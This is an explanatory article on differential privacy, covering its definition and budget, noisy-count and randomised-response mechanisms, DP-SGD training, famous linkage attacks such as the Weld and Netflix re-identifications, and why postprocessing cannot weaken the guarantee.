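# Differential privacy, linkage attacks and the reconstruction of partly known training records

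## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. A randomized procedure meets the standard if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by only a small, bounded amount. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have since built systems on it, and machine-learning researchers use it as their main formal standard for training models on sensitive data.

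People want this guarantee because statistics that look harmless can reveal private facts about a person when they are combined. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of two professors who use the same student database and don't know about each other's articles. In March, one publishes that 202 of the 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000. In April, the other publishes that the figure is 201 out of 3,004. A reader who sees both articles and knows that a student named John left at the end of March can work out that John's parents earn over $350,000, even though neither article gave information about an individual.

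Differential privacy (DP) protects people's records by adding small random errors to published numbers. Its exact guarantee determines whether this still works against somebody who combines a release with information from elsewhere, and whether somebody who already knows part of a person's record can use the release to recover the rest.

### The definition

A dataset can be treated as a table in which each row is a record, usually about one person, and each column is an attribute, such as age or diagnosis. A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes in the table and produces an output, such as a single count, a synthetic table or the weights of a trained model. Because the procedure is randomised, the same table can lead to different outputs, each with some probability. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except for one row, which holds your record in the first dataset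 and somebody else's in the second.

A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Swapping one record for another can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small slack δ. The inequality must hold with D and D′ exchanged, so it also limits how far a probability can fall.

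The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data, so it would be perfectly private but useless. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide by Google researchers, lists typical choices of ε as below 1 for ordinary database statistics and up to 10 for deep learning. Without knowing ε, you therefore learn little from the statement that a system "uses differential privacy".

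Even a small slack δ can leave some people with no protection. Suppose a mechanism goes through the table and publishes each row in full with probability δ. This satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 1/10,000, it would expose about a hundred people completely. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe a mechanism of this kind and reject it as a "lottery" that sacrifices a few people on every run. This is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. The common mechanisms don't fail this badly. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that with Gaussian noise, for instance, when the bound for one ε fails, a looser bound with a larger ε still holds.

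Researchers disagree somewhat about what "differ in one record" should mean. The version above replaces a record, so both datasets have the same size. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its glossary entry *bounded differential privacy* that a mechanism may then publish the exact number of records without noise. Many papers instead add or remove a record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with budget ε under the add-or-remove version has a budget of up to 2ε under the replace-one version. For the same ε, the replace-one guarantee is therefore stronger, by about a factor of two.

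### Two mechanisms at ε = 1

Randomised response is a survey technique from the 1960s that satisfies the definition. Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person answers truthfully with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and gives the opposite answer with probability 0.27. If one person's true answer changed from no to yes, the probability that they answer "yes" would rise from 0.27 to 0.73, a factor of exactly e, and nobody else's answer would be affected. So the survey is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

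An individual answer still carries some information. Someone who initially thought a respondent equally likely to be an evader or not could guess "evader" after seeing a "yes" and be right 73% of the time. This figure is e^ε/(e^ε + 1) at ε = 1. According to *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025), the same expression is the highest accuracy an attacker can reach in telling two neighbouring datasets apart under any mechanism with δ = 0, so randomised response leaks as much about each person as its privacy budget allows.

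The researcher can still estimate the total because she knows the odds of a false answer. If 1,000 of the 10,000 respondents are evaders, about 730 evaders will truthfully answer "yes" and about 2,420 other people will do so falsely, for a total of about 3,150. She subtracts the false answers she expects and rescales the result. Her estimate will be 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 96 people.

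The second mechanism is a noisy count. A hospital holds 10,000 records and wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Replacing one record changes the true count by at most 1. The hospital adds random noise to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). Suppose the true count is 100 in one dataset and 101 in its neighbour. The distances from any published value t to 100 and to 101 differ by at most 1. With ε = 1, the probability densities at t therefore differ by at most a factor of e, as the definition requires.

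The noise here has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time, regardless of the hospital's size. At the same ε and for the same number of people, this mechanism is typically off by about 1.4 and the other by about 96. DP is a requirement that many procedures can meet, some far more accurately than others.

In the primer's story, if the university had allowed only noisy counts, the professors might have received 204 in March and 199 in April. The difference of five is mostly noise, so a reader can learn very little from it about John's parents.

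The same method works for other numerical results. The designer calculates the most that one record can change the answer, called the sensitivity, and scales the noise to the sensitivity divided by ε. A count has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes with no upper limit has infinite sensitivity, because a single income could change it by any amount, so designers first clip each income to a fixed range.

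### Who adds the noise, and what counts as a record

The difference between 96 and 1.4 comes from where the noise is added. The hospital uses central DP, in which a trusted curator collects the raw data and adds noise once, to the answer. The tax survey uses local DP, in which each person randomises their own data before anybody else sees it, so the total includes noise added 10,000 times. Joseph Near and David Darais, in NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, explain the choice in terms of trust. An intruder who breaks into the server gets the raw table in the central model, because DP protects only the published output, but gets only noisy data in the local model. Google's RAPPOR system and Apple's data collection used local DP for this reason, which made their results less accurate. Apple's estimates of how often people use each emoji are useful only for the most popular ones.

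Anyone applying differential privacy has to decide what counts as "one record" in the definition. This is called the privacy unit, and the choice can matter more than ε. In a medical table with one row per patient, protecting a row protects a person. In a collection of emails or web visits, one person may account for hundreds of rows, so a guarantee for each row gives that person much weaker protection. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which each user contributes up to 20 training examples and the training run has ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. For a whole user, the guarantee has ε = 40 and δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A factor of e⁴⁰ is more than 10¹⁷, so the guarantee is practically meaningless at the level of the person. They suggest using a mechanism that protects whole users directly, or lowering the cap on examples per user.

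*Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, describes one intermediate unit, which hides whether a person ever visited a given website but not whether they went once or many times. This might be a sensible compromise for browsing data, but it is a different guarantee from hiding the person's entire history, even with the same ε.

### Several releases, and trained models

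If one mechanism satisfies the definition with (ε₁, δ₁) and another with (ε₂, δ₂), publishing both outputs from the same data satisfies it with a total privacy budget of (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). This is easy to show when δ₁ and δ₂ are zero. With independent noise, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of their two probabilities. Swapping a record multiplies the first by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂).

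The hospital's count shows why some rule like this is unavoidable. If the hospital answers the same question a hundred times, with fresh noise and ε = 1 each time, anybody can average the answers and reduce the error from about 1.4 to about 0.14, which is enough to tell 100 from 101 nearly every time. The total ε is then 100, at which the definition guarantees almost no privacy. A curator can prevent this by fixing a maximum total ε in advance and refusing to answer once the sum reaches it. Dwork and colleagues prove that this works even when the analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers.

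Values of ε also add up across institutions. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each make a release with a guarantee of ε, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε, even if the hospitals don't know of each other. In that case nobody has chosen the total, which grows with every further release that draws on the same person's data.

Training a neural network involves thousands of small releases, so tracking their combined privacy loss is especially important. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a batch of examples, computes each one's gradient (the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly increase the error on that example), and moves the parameters a small step against the average. DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out in its standard form, first shrinks every gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no example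 can dominate the step. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum, where σ is a noise multiplier set by the designer. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) writes the update as θ ← θ − η · (sum of clipped gradients + noise)/|B|, where θ is the parameters, η is the learning rate and |B| is the number of examples in the batch. A procedure called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε over all the steps, which is much smaller than the figure plain addition would give. The guarantee also covers the finished model and anything computed from it without using the training data again. The noise reduces accuracy, often significantly according to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), and handling each example's gradient separately takes more computation and memory.

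### A property of the mechanism, and a comparison of two worlds

Differential privacy is a property of the method that produces a number, so nobody can tell whether a published number is differentially private just by looking at it. A noisy count may come out as exactly 100 when the true count is 100, and then it looks the same as a count without noise. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a school that publishes a harmless-looking "representative" grade average of 3.5. If the school simply picked the alphabetically first student, it has published that student's grades. Suppose the school instead combines the most common first name, the most common surname and the average grade, and announces that "John Smith" has a 3.1. If a real John Smith joins the class a week later, the announcement reveals nothing about his records, because the school never used them.

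The same goes for synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that generating such records from sensitive data does not in itself protect anyone; the generating procedure has to satisfy the definition of differential privacy. A proof that it does covers only the procedure as written down, and the code that implements it can differ.

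Differential privacy limits how much the probabilities of a mechanism's outputs can change when your record is replaced with another. Everyone else's data and the attacker's existing knowledge stay the same. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the idea to the 2020 US census, compares what an attacker would conclude about you after the real release with what the attacker would conclude if the Census Bureau had scrubbed your information beforehand. The comparison does not involve what the attacker believed before any release. For example, an insurer may learn from a study that smokers get lung disease and apply this to a smoker it knows about, but it would have drawn nearly the same conclusion without that smoker's record.

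The definition makes no assumption about what the attacker knows. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues state the guarantee for an attacker who has the entire dataset and one further record, and wants to find out only whether the mechanism's input included that record. When δ is zero, the attacker's odds can change by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50% confidence can reach at most 73% at ε = 1, but near certainty at ε = 10.

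## What is a linkage attack?

A linkage attack combines a release with outside information to identify a person or learn more about them. Either source may look harmless by itself. The two most famous cases involve a hospital file from the 1990s and a set of film ratings from 2006. Neither release used differential privacy, but people cite both as examples of what it should prevent.

### Governor Weld's hospital record

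In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which buys health insurance for state employees, held data on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, with nearly a hundred attributes for each medical visit. It removed the names, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The rows still contained each patient's ZIP code (the US postal code), date of birth and sex, as well as diagnoses, procedures and medications.

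Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, as she recounts in *k-Anonymity* (2002). The list gave every voter's name and address, along with the same three fields as the medical records: ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Anyone with both files could match them on those fields and put names to diagnoses. Sweeney looked for William Weld, the state's governor, who lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. In 1997 she used these details to pick out his medical records.

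Quasi-identifiers are attributes that don't identify anyone on their own but may identify one person when combined. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans had a combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth that was probably unique.

A unique match on the voter list doesn't prove that the hospital record is Weld's. The record could belong to another man with the same ZIP code and date of birth who never registered to vote. Weld was a special case because his presence in both files was public knowledge. Press photographs showed him voting. He was a state employee, and newspapers reported that he spent a night in hospital after collapsing on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. If you know that Weld is in the medical file, and only one patient there has his ZIP code, date of birth and sex, that patient is Weld unless the data contain an error, even if other men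 in Cambridge share his date of birth.

### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a million-dollar contest to improve its recommendations. It had replaced the names with numbers, and the file had no ZIP codes or birth dates that could be matched to other records. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that the ratings themselves were enough to identify people.

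Their attacker knows a few films that the target has watched, with approximate ratings and dates. An algorithm scores every row of the release by how well it matches this knowledge. A film adds more to the score if the ratings and dates are close, and if few subscribers have rated it, because a match on an obscure film rules out more subscribers. The algorithm accepts the highest-scoring row only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Otherwise it reports no match, because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight and the target might well be missing. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's row and ran the search again, the algorithm usually reported no match.

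The attacker could identify 99% of the subscribers in the file from eight ratings each, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. These figures come from simulations that took the attacker's knowledge from the released rows and added errors to it.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with real outside information from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly and often under their own names. The site's terms restrict automated collection, so they used only a few dozen users. Two of these users each matched a Netflix record, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best record. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. One matched user's Netflix record contained ratings of political and religious films, and of films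 with gay themes, that he had not posted on IMDb. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this a proof of concept. They had no independent way to confirm the two matches, and the sample was too small to estimate what share of IMDb users an attacker could find in the Netflix data.

The Netflix case also made it harder to say what a quasi-identifier is. Sweeney assumed that a publisher could list in advance the fields an outsider might know. A publisher of film ratings can't predict which ratings an outsider will know, because a colleague might mention any of thousands of films in conversation. Narayanan and Shmatikov's retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019), lists later attacks on location traces, credit card records, browsing histories and writing style. Making a few fields coarser does little against these attacks when the data contain hundreds of observations about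 each person.

### Do these cases generalise?

The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones is the best-known critic of the Weld story. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) points out that the voter list had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people. Without the news reports, an attacker could not have ruled out an unregistered man with Weld's birthday. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged fifty in Weld's ZIP code. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shares Weld's is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. Barth-Jones concludes that an attacker using the voter list alone had at best a two-in-three chance of being right. He calls the belief that an attacker can rule out everybody else "the myth of the perfect population register".

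Barth-Jones's estimate is probably too low. No other man on the voter list for the ZIP code had Weld's date of birth, so the match could be wrong only because of a man who wasn't on the list. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of voting-age residents were not on it. If this was also true of fifty-year-old men, about 60 of them were missing from the list, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is about 85%. He is still right that the list could not make the match certain.

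Barth-Jones also argues that the rules have changed. Under the "Safe Harbor" standard in US health privacy law, in force since 2003, a hospital may release the year of birth but not the full date, and usually only the first three digits of the ZIP code. Weld would share those details with 7,299 other people. In 2011 the US health department had a team of statisticians use commercial data to attack about 15,000 records that met this standard, and they correctly identified two patients. Barth-Jones and El Emam (2015) raised a similar objection to a study of credit card records from 1.1 million people, arguing that a pattern of purchases that is unique in a sample will often not be unique in the whole population.

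Sweeney replied with more data. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, she maintains that she found Weld using only his date of birth, sex and ZIP code. She then took newspaper stories about hospital visits in Washington State and searched for the patients in health records that the state shared without names. According to Data Privacy Lab's *Re-Identification of Washington State's Health Data* (2013), 35 of 81 stories (43%) matched exactly one record, and a reporter checked the matches by contacting the patients. People whose hospital visits make the news are not typical patients, so the 43% match rate is not the risk for an average patient. But the study does show that people less prominent than a governor can be re-identified, and employers and lenders often know the same kind of facts as a newspaper. Sweeney reports in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many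 Others May Know* that Washington tightened its rules after the study.

Powar and Beresford (2023) give a different reply in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on datasets. They argue that Barth-Jones confuses two threats. A method that fails on most of a dataset can still seriously harm one chosen person, and an attacker who targets a particular person will often know more than a voter list contains. They add that an attacker today can replace the perfect register with many overlapping partial ones. Their example is a Catholic official whom reporters identified in 2021 by matching a phone's movements, recorded in location data from the dating app Grindr, to his home and workplace. Grindr called this technically infeasible, but the official resigned.

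I think both sides are right about different risks.

Barth-Jones's figures are useful for a randomly chosen patient, one set of rules and one outside file, but we can learn little from them about an attacker with a file unknown to the publisher. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore want to require publishers to show that nobody can link their data to individuals. In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) go further and see no evidence that removing identifiers works at all, but the 15,000-record trial is at least some evidence that it works against one kind of attacker.

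### Narrow and broad definitions

Sweeney defines linkage narrowly, as joining two tables on the quasi-identifiers they share. Her remedy, k-anonymity, makes these fields coarser until every combination of values appears in at least k rows. But a table that meets this condition can still reveal a person's diagnosis. In one of her own examples, where k = 2, two rows describe black women born in 1965 whose ZIP codes begin with 0213, and both women have hypertension. A neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table can't tell which row is hers, but still learns her diagnosis.

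European data-protection authorities use a broader scheme with three risks:

- **Singling out** means isolating one person's record, with or without a name.
- **Linkability** means connecting two records about the same person or group.
- **Inference** means deducing an attribute, with significant probability, from other attributes.

The neighbour inferred something without singling anyone out. Sweeney's join is an example of linkability, which is only one of the three risks in this scheme.

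Powar and Beresford use the broadest definition, in which a linkage attack is the assembly of an "identifying record", a collection of facts that the attacker asserts are all true of at least one person. They judge the record by the size of its anonymity set, which is the number of people in the world who fit all the facts, and by the attacker's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the facts describe the same person or people. In Weld's case the anonymity set contains one person from the start, because the attacker begins with a named man. Barth-Jones's objection is about confidence, which is high if the attacker knows about the hospital stay and lower if the attacker has only the voter list.

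An attacker can often make the record more trustworthy by leaving out a doubtful fact, but more people will then match it.

Powar and Beresford sorted 94 published attacks into nine types according to what the attacker starts with and what they want to obtain. They class the Weld case as "nosy" targeted re-identification, in which the attacker already knows that the target is in the data and wants to learn more about them. They class the Netflix case as "blind", because the attacker must also establish that the target is in the data. Most of the attacks were easy to classify, but nosy and blind re-identification were hard to tell apart, because it was often unclear from the papers whether the researchers had also tested people who weren't in the data.

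The definition is so broad that it also covers recognising a friend in the street by linking a face to your memory of it. It is therefore not very surprising that all 94 attacks fit. Sorting the attacks is more useful than showing that they fit, because it makes people state what an attacker has to know beforehand.

### Membership, attributes and whole records

Three terms for attacks come up constantly in research on differential privacy, and a small invented table can illustrate all of them. A clinic has four patients:

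| Patient | Age | District | Smoker | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34 | North | no | no |
| Ben | 52 | North | yes | yes |
| Chloe | 58 | South | no | yes |
| Dev | 67 | South | yes | no |

The clinic keeps the table secret and publishes four exact counts. It has two patients with diabetes. Both are over 50, one lives in the North district, and one smokes.

**Membership inference** means working out whether a known record was in the data. Suppose an attacker knows everything about Ben, including his diabetes, and has the records of the clinic's other patients, Ana, Chloe and Dev. She wants to know whether Ben attends the clinic too. The clinic reports two patients with diabetes, and only one of the other three has it, so Ben must be a patient.

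Real attackers can succeed with much less. Dwork and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on genetic studies that had published only how common each gene variant was among their participants. The attacker needed the target's DNA and the frequency of each variant in the general population. If the target's DNA resembles the study's frequencies more than the population's across a great many variants, the target probably took part. The US National Institutes of Health restricted access to such statistics as a result.

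**Attribute inference** means working out an unknown attribute of a person from known ones. Ben's colleague knows that he attends the clinic and is its only patient over 50 from the North district, but she doesn't know whether he has diabetes. She learns from the counts that both patients with diabetes are over 50 and that one of them lives in the North, so she can conclude that Ben has diabetes.

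**Reconstruction** means recovering whole records, or everything about them that the attacker doesn't already know. Suppose an attacker knows the age, district and smoking habits of all four patients and wants the whole diabetes column. Write a, b, c and d for the four patients' entries, with 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. The published counts give four equations:

a + b + c + d = 2
b + c + d = 2
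a + b = 1
b + d = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 0. Then b = 1, d = 0 and c = 1, so the attacker knows everybody's diagnosis.

Researchers use "reconstruction" in two ways. Dwork and colleagues mean an attack that recovers a secret attribute for nearly everybody in a dataset. Other papers mean the recovery of a single missing record by an attacker who already has all the others. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) notes that much recent theory assumes this second attacker because she is close to the one in the definition of differential privacy, while attackers with partial knowledge of many records have been studied less.

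They also point out that membership inference, which differential privacy limits most directly, is often not what people worry about. For example, people may want to keep their answers to a national census private even though taking part is no secret. They judge each of these attacks by comparing the attacker with a baseline attacker who lacks some of her advantages, usually access to the release.

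### Does differential privacy stop linkage?

Whether a differentially private count prevents linkage depends on how linkage is defined. If it means joining two tables of records, the count does prevent it, but only because a count has no rows to join. A release can be safe from linkage in this narrow sense and still offer no privacy. The clinic's exact counts had no rows either, but they revealed every diagnosis.

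Differential privacy helps here by adding noise to the published counts. If the clinic published all four counts with a total budget of ε = 1, it would add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 5.7 to each. True values of 1 and 2 would then be almost impossible to tell apart, so the attacker could no longer get a reliable answer from the equations.

Synthetic data have rows that anybody can join to a voter list, and some of those rows may match a real person. But if the procedure that generated the data is differentially private with a small ε, a match would have been nearly as likely without that person's record, so it is only weak evidence about them.

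A 2014 textbook on differential privacy says that the technique brings "automatic neutralization of linkage attacks". The blog post *Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* checks this claim against Powar and Beresford's types of linkage attack. It finds that differential privacy protects against essentially all the attacks on people in the dataset, because it gives each of them plausible deniability about being in it. The post also cites a proof for a formal version of singling out.

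Everybody knew that Weld was in the file, so deniability about membership would not have helped him. Differential privacy still protects somebody in his position, because its definition also covers changes to the contents of a record. A given output must be nearly as likely if his row shows a different diagnosis.

Two of Powar and Beresford's types of attack don't require the target to be in the data. In these, the attacker learns something about a group, or applies a general pattern to a person. For example, somebody might use a dataset to find out which sexual health clinic people of a certain ethnicity visit most, or infer a stranger's ethnicity from the places he goes. Differential privacy allows both, just as it allows an insurer to apply the findings of a study of smokers to a smoker it knows about. Powar and Beresford count this kind of learning as an attack, but Dwork and colleagues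 call it "the attack that isn't", because finding such patterns is the purpose of statistics.

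## Why can postprocessing not undo the guarantee?

After a hospital publishes a noisy count, anyone can round it, average it with other figures, feed it into a model or compare it with a voter list. These computations are called postprocessing, as long as they don't use the private data again. Postprocessing cannot weaken differential privacy. If a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any function of its output, then f(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

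### The proof

Suppose first that f is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of final results. Let T be the preimage of S, which is the set of all mechanism outputs that f turns into a member of S. The final result is in S exactly when the mechanism's output is in T, so

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

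The middle inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to T. The definition holds for every set of outputs, so it holds for T, however complicated f is.

An attacker may also use her own randomness. We can treat her as flipping all her coins in advance, recording the result, w, and then applying a deterministic function f_w, for which the inequality above holds. Her coins are independent of the dataset, so each w has the same probability under D and D′. Averaging both sides over w therefore gives the same inequality for the randomised f, because e^ε and δ are constants. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) states the result for f-DP, a more general definition that describes a mechanism by a curve of error rates instead of two numbers.

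The proof doesn't depend on how long f takes to compute. A differentially private count has no hidden message to decode, unlike an encrypted file, which may become readable when computers get faster or somebody finds a better algorithm. Dwork and Roth (2014) note that virtually all the algorithms in their textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, protect against attackers with unlimited computing power.

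The guarantee also holds if the attacker knows exactly how the mechanism works. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* lists this as a requirement for any good privacy definition. For the 2010 census, the Census Bureau swapped some households' data and kept the swap rate secret, so statisticians could not correct for the effect of swapping. With differential privacy, an agency can publish its code and everything about the noise except the random values.

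### What the attacker can come to believe

The definition limits the probabilities of outputs, but people usually care about what somebody will conclude about them. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose the attacker knows every record except the target's, and is considering two possible values for it, a and b. Let D_a and D_b be the datasets with each value filled in. After she sees an output t,

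new odds of a against b = old odds × Pr[M(D_a) = t] / Pr[M(D_b) = t].

D_a and D_b are neighbours, so if δ = 0 the fraction on the right is between e^(−ε) and e^ε. (For a continuous output such as a Laplace count, the fraction is a ratio of densities.) The old odds include everything the attacker knows about the target from elsewhere. This knowledge can make her nearly certain before the release, but the release can't change her odds by more than a factor of e^ε.

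The hospital publishes its count with ε = 1. The attacker knows that exactly 100 of the other patients have the disease, so the true count is 101 if the target has it and 100 if not. She initially gives the target a 10% chance of having it, or odds of 1 to 9. The published count is 103.2, which is 3.2 away from 100 and 2.2 from 101, so it is e times as likely if the target has the disease as if not. Her odds become e to 9, or about 23%.

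Any published value above 101 would have the same effect, even 250. Any value below 100 would lower her estimate to about 4%, and a value of 100.5 would leave it at 10%. Suppose she sees only whether the published value was above 100.5. A "yes" has a probability of 0.70 if the target has the disease and 0.30 if not, so it multiplies her odds by 2.3 and raises her estimate to about 20%. Reducing the value to a yes or no loses some evidence, and she can't recover it by further computation on the "yes".

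### When the attacker doesn't know the other records

Researchers often assume the attacker knows all the other records because, as *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains, any change in her beliefs must then come from the target's own record. The limit of e^ε also holds for an attacker who doesn't know the other records, if she believes they are unrelated to the target's.

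The limit of e^ε can fail if the attacker believes that the records are correlated. Suppose ten members of a household are patients, and she is sure that either all ten have an infection or none do, with a 50% chance of each. The true count is 110 or 100, and if the hospital publishes 110, her odds that the target is infected rise to e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. Dwork and colleagues allowed for this in their 2006 version, in which an attacker who is missing k records can change her probabilities by a factor of up to e^(kε). Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, show that the factor approaches e^(nε) when all n records depend completely on one another. They conclude that the limit of e^ε covers only the part of a person's record that the other records can't explain.

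Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, prove a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker believes beforehand, including beliefs about households. They compare what the attacker concludes from the real release with what she would conclude if a fixed default value replaced the target's record. For a mechanism with δ = 0, the probabilities she assigns to any possible dataset in the two cases differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε). The exponent is 2ε because the probability of the output appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, and each can change by up to a factor of e^ε.

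In the household example, suppose the hospital counts the target as healthy regardless of her record, and the attacker knows this. The true count is then 109 or 100. A published value of 110 gives odds of e^9, or about 8,100 to 1, that the household is infected. The other nine records alone would therefore have made the attacker almost certain.

### What changes when δ is above zero

With δ above zero, a few outputs can shift the odds by far more than e^ε. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the comparison still works with high probability if δ is small enough. For n records, the probabilities an attacker gives to any statement with and without a person's data differ by at most e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ), except with probability 4√(nδ). With 10,000 records, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the gap is at most 0.35, except with probability 0.0004. This bound is quite loose. At ε = 1 it is useless, because it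 allows a gap of 19 and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The bound also assumes that the data are drawn from the attacker's own beliefs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give a counterexample, due to Dwork and McSherry, in which her beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose all 10,000 patients have a disease, but the attacker is unsure about the first patient and certain that nobody else has it. The hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the count and publishes the result, a number near 10,000. This result is extremely unlikely if the true count is 0 or 1, but it is about e^400 times more likely if the count is 1 than if it is 0, so she becomes certain that the first patient has the disease. With Laplace noise and ε = 1, her odds would have changed by a factor of e.

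### Removing noise

Removing noise from a published number by postprocessing does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Postprocessing can make the number much more accurate, and attackers can do this as well as statisticians.

Suppose nobody in the hospital has a certain rare disease. With ε = 1, the noisy count is negative half the time. Anybody can replace negative values with zero, which halves the average error from 1 to 0.5. This doesn't help an attacker who knows that none of the other patients have the disease and wants to know about the last one. A negative count is e times as likely if the last patient is healthy as if they have the disease. The same is true of a zero after the correction, so the attacker learns the same from either.

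Statisticians can also improve noisy counts by using the fact that the true counts must add up. Suppose the hospital publishes noisy counts of 61 patients with a disease in the North district, 45 in the South and 100 in total. Replacing one record can change these three counts by a combined 2, so at ε = 1 the hospital uses Laplace noise with scale 2, and each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The district counts add up to 106 instead of 100. The best weighted average gives two-thirds of the weight to the published total and one-third to the sum of the districts, because the sum contains two noise terms. This gives 102, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The new estimate is more accurate than the published total and doesn't weaken privacy, because the ε = 1 guarantee already covered anyone who sees all three numbers and combines them as well as possible.

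Averaging a hundred noisy answers doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because together they only ever had a guarantee of ε = 100.

An attacker can also use outside knowledge to remove noise. If she knows that about 1% of people nationwide have a disease, and the noisy count for a village of 50 is 6, her best guess is that the true count is 1. Her guess is much more accurate than the published count, but most of the improvement comes from the national rate.

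### The premises

The theorem applies only if the output came from a differentially private mechanism with the stated ε and δ, and a bug in the code could mean that it didn't. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for mistakes. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* cites evidence that errors in an older, secret protection system distorted some US statistics on people over 65 by up to 15%.

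The function also must not use the private data again. Suppose the hospital wants to avoid large errors, so it keeps drawing new noise until the published count is within 2 of the truth. To do this, it has to check the true count each time. If the true count is 100, it can publish anything from 98 to 102, and if the true count is 101, anything from 99 to 103. An attacker who sees 98.4 can therefore rule out 101. If the true count is 100 and ε = 1, about 13% of releases would let an attacker do this.

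Finally, the data must not have leaked in any other way. If a nurse tells a reporter that the exact count is 101, the attacker in the earlier example knows that the target has the disease, whatever noise the hospital adds. The noisy count still adds at most a factor of e^ε to what the attacker learned from the nurse, provided that the nurse's information was independent of the noise. But if the noise itself leaks, the attacker can subtract it and get the exact count.

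### Privacy definitions without this property

Under some reasonable-looking definitions of privacy, postprocessing can weaken the guarantee. One such definition measures how often an output raises the odds by more than some limit. Suppose Jessie has cancer, and a hospital answers the question "Does Jessie have cancer?" twice by randomised response, with ε = 1 each time. Both answers are "yes" with probability 0.53, which multiplies the odds that she has cancer by e². If the answers disagree, they cancel out. If somebody deletes the second answer, the remaining one is "yes" with probability 0.73, which multiplies the odds by e. With a limit of a factor of 2, the chance of exceeding it has risen from 53% to 73%, so deleting information seems to have made Jessie's privacy worse. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* uses an example of this kind to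 rule out such measures.

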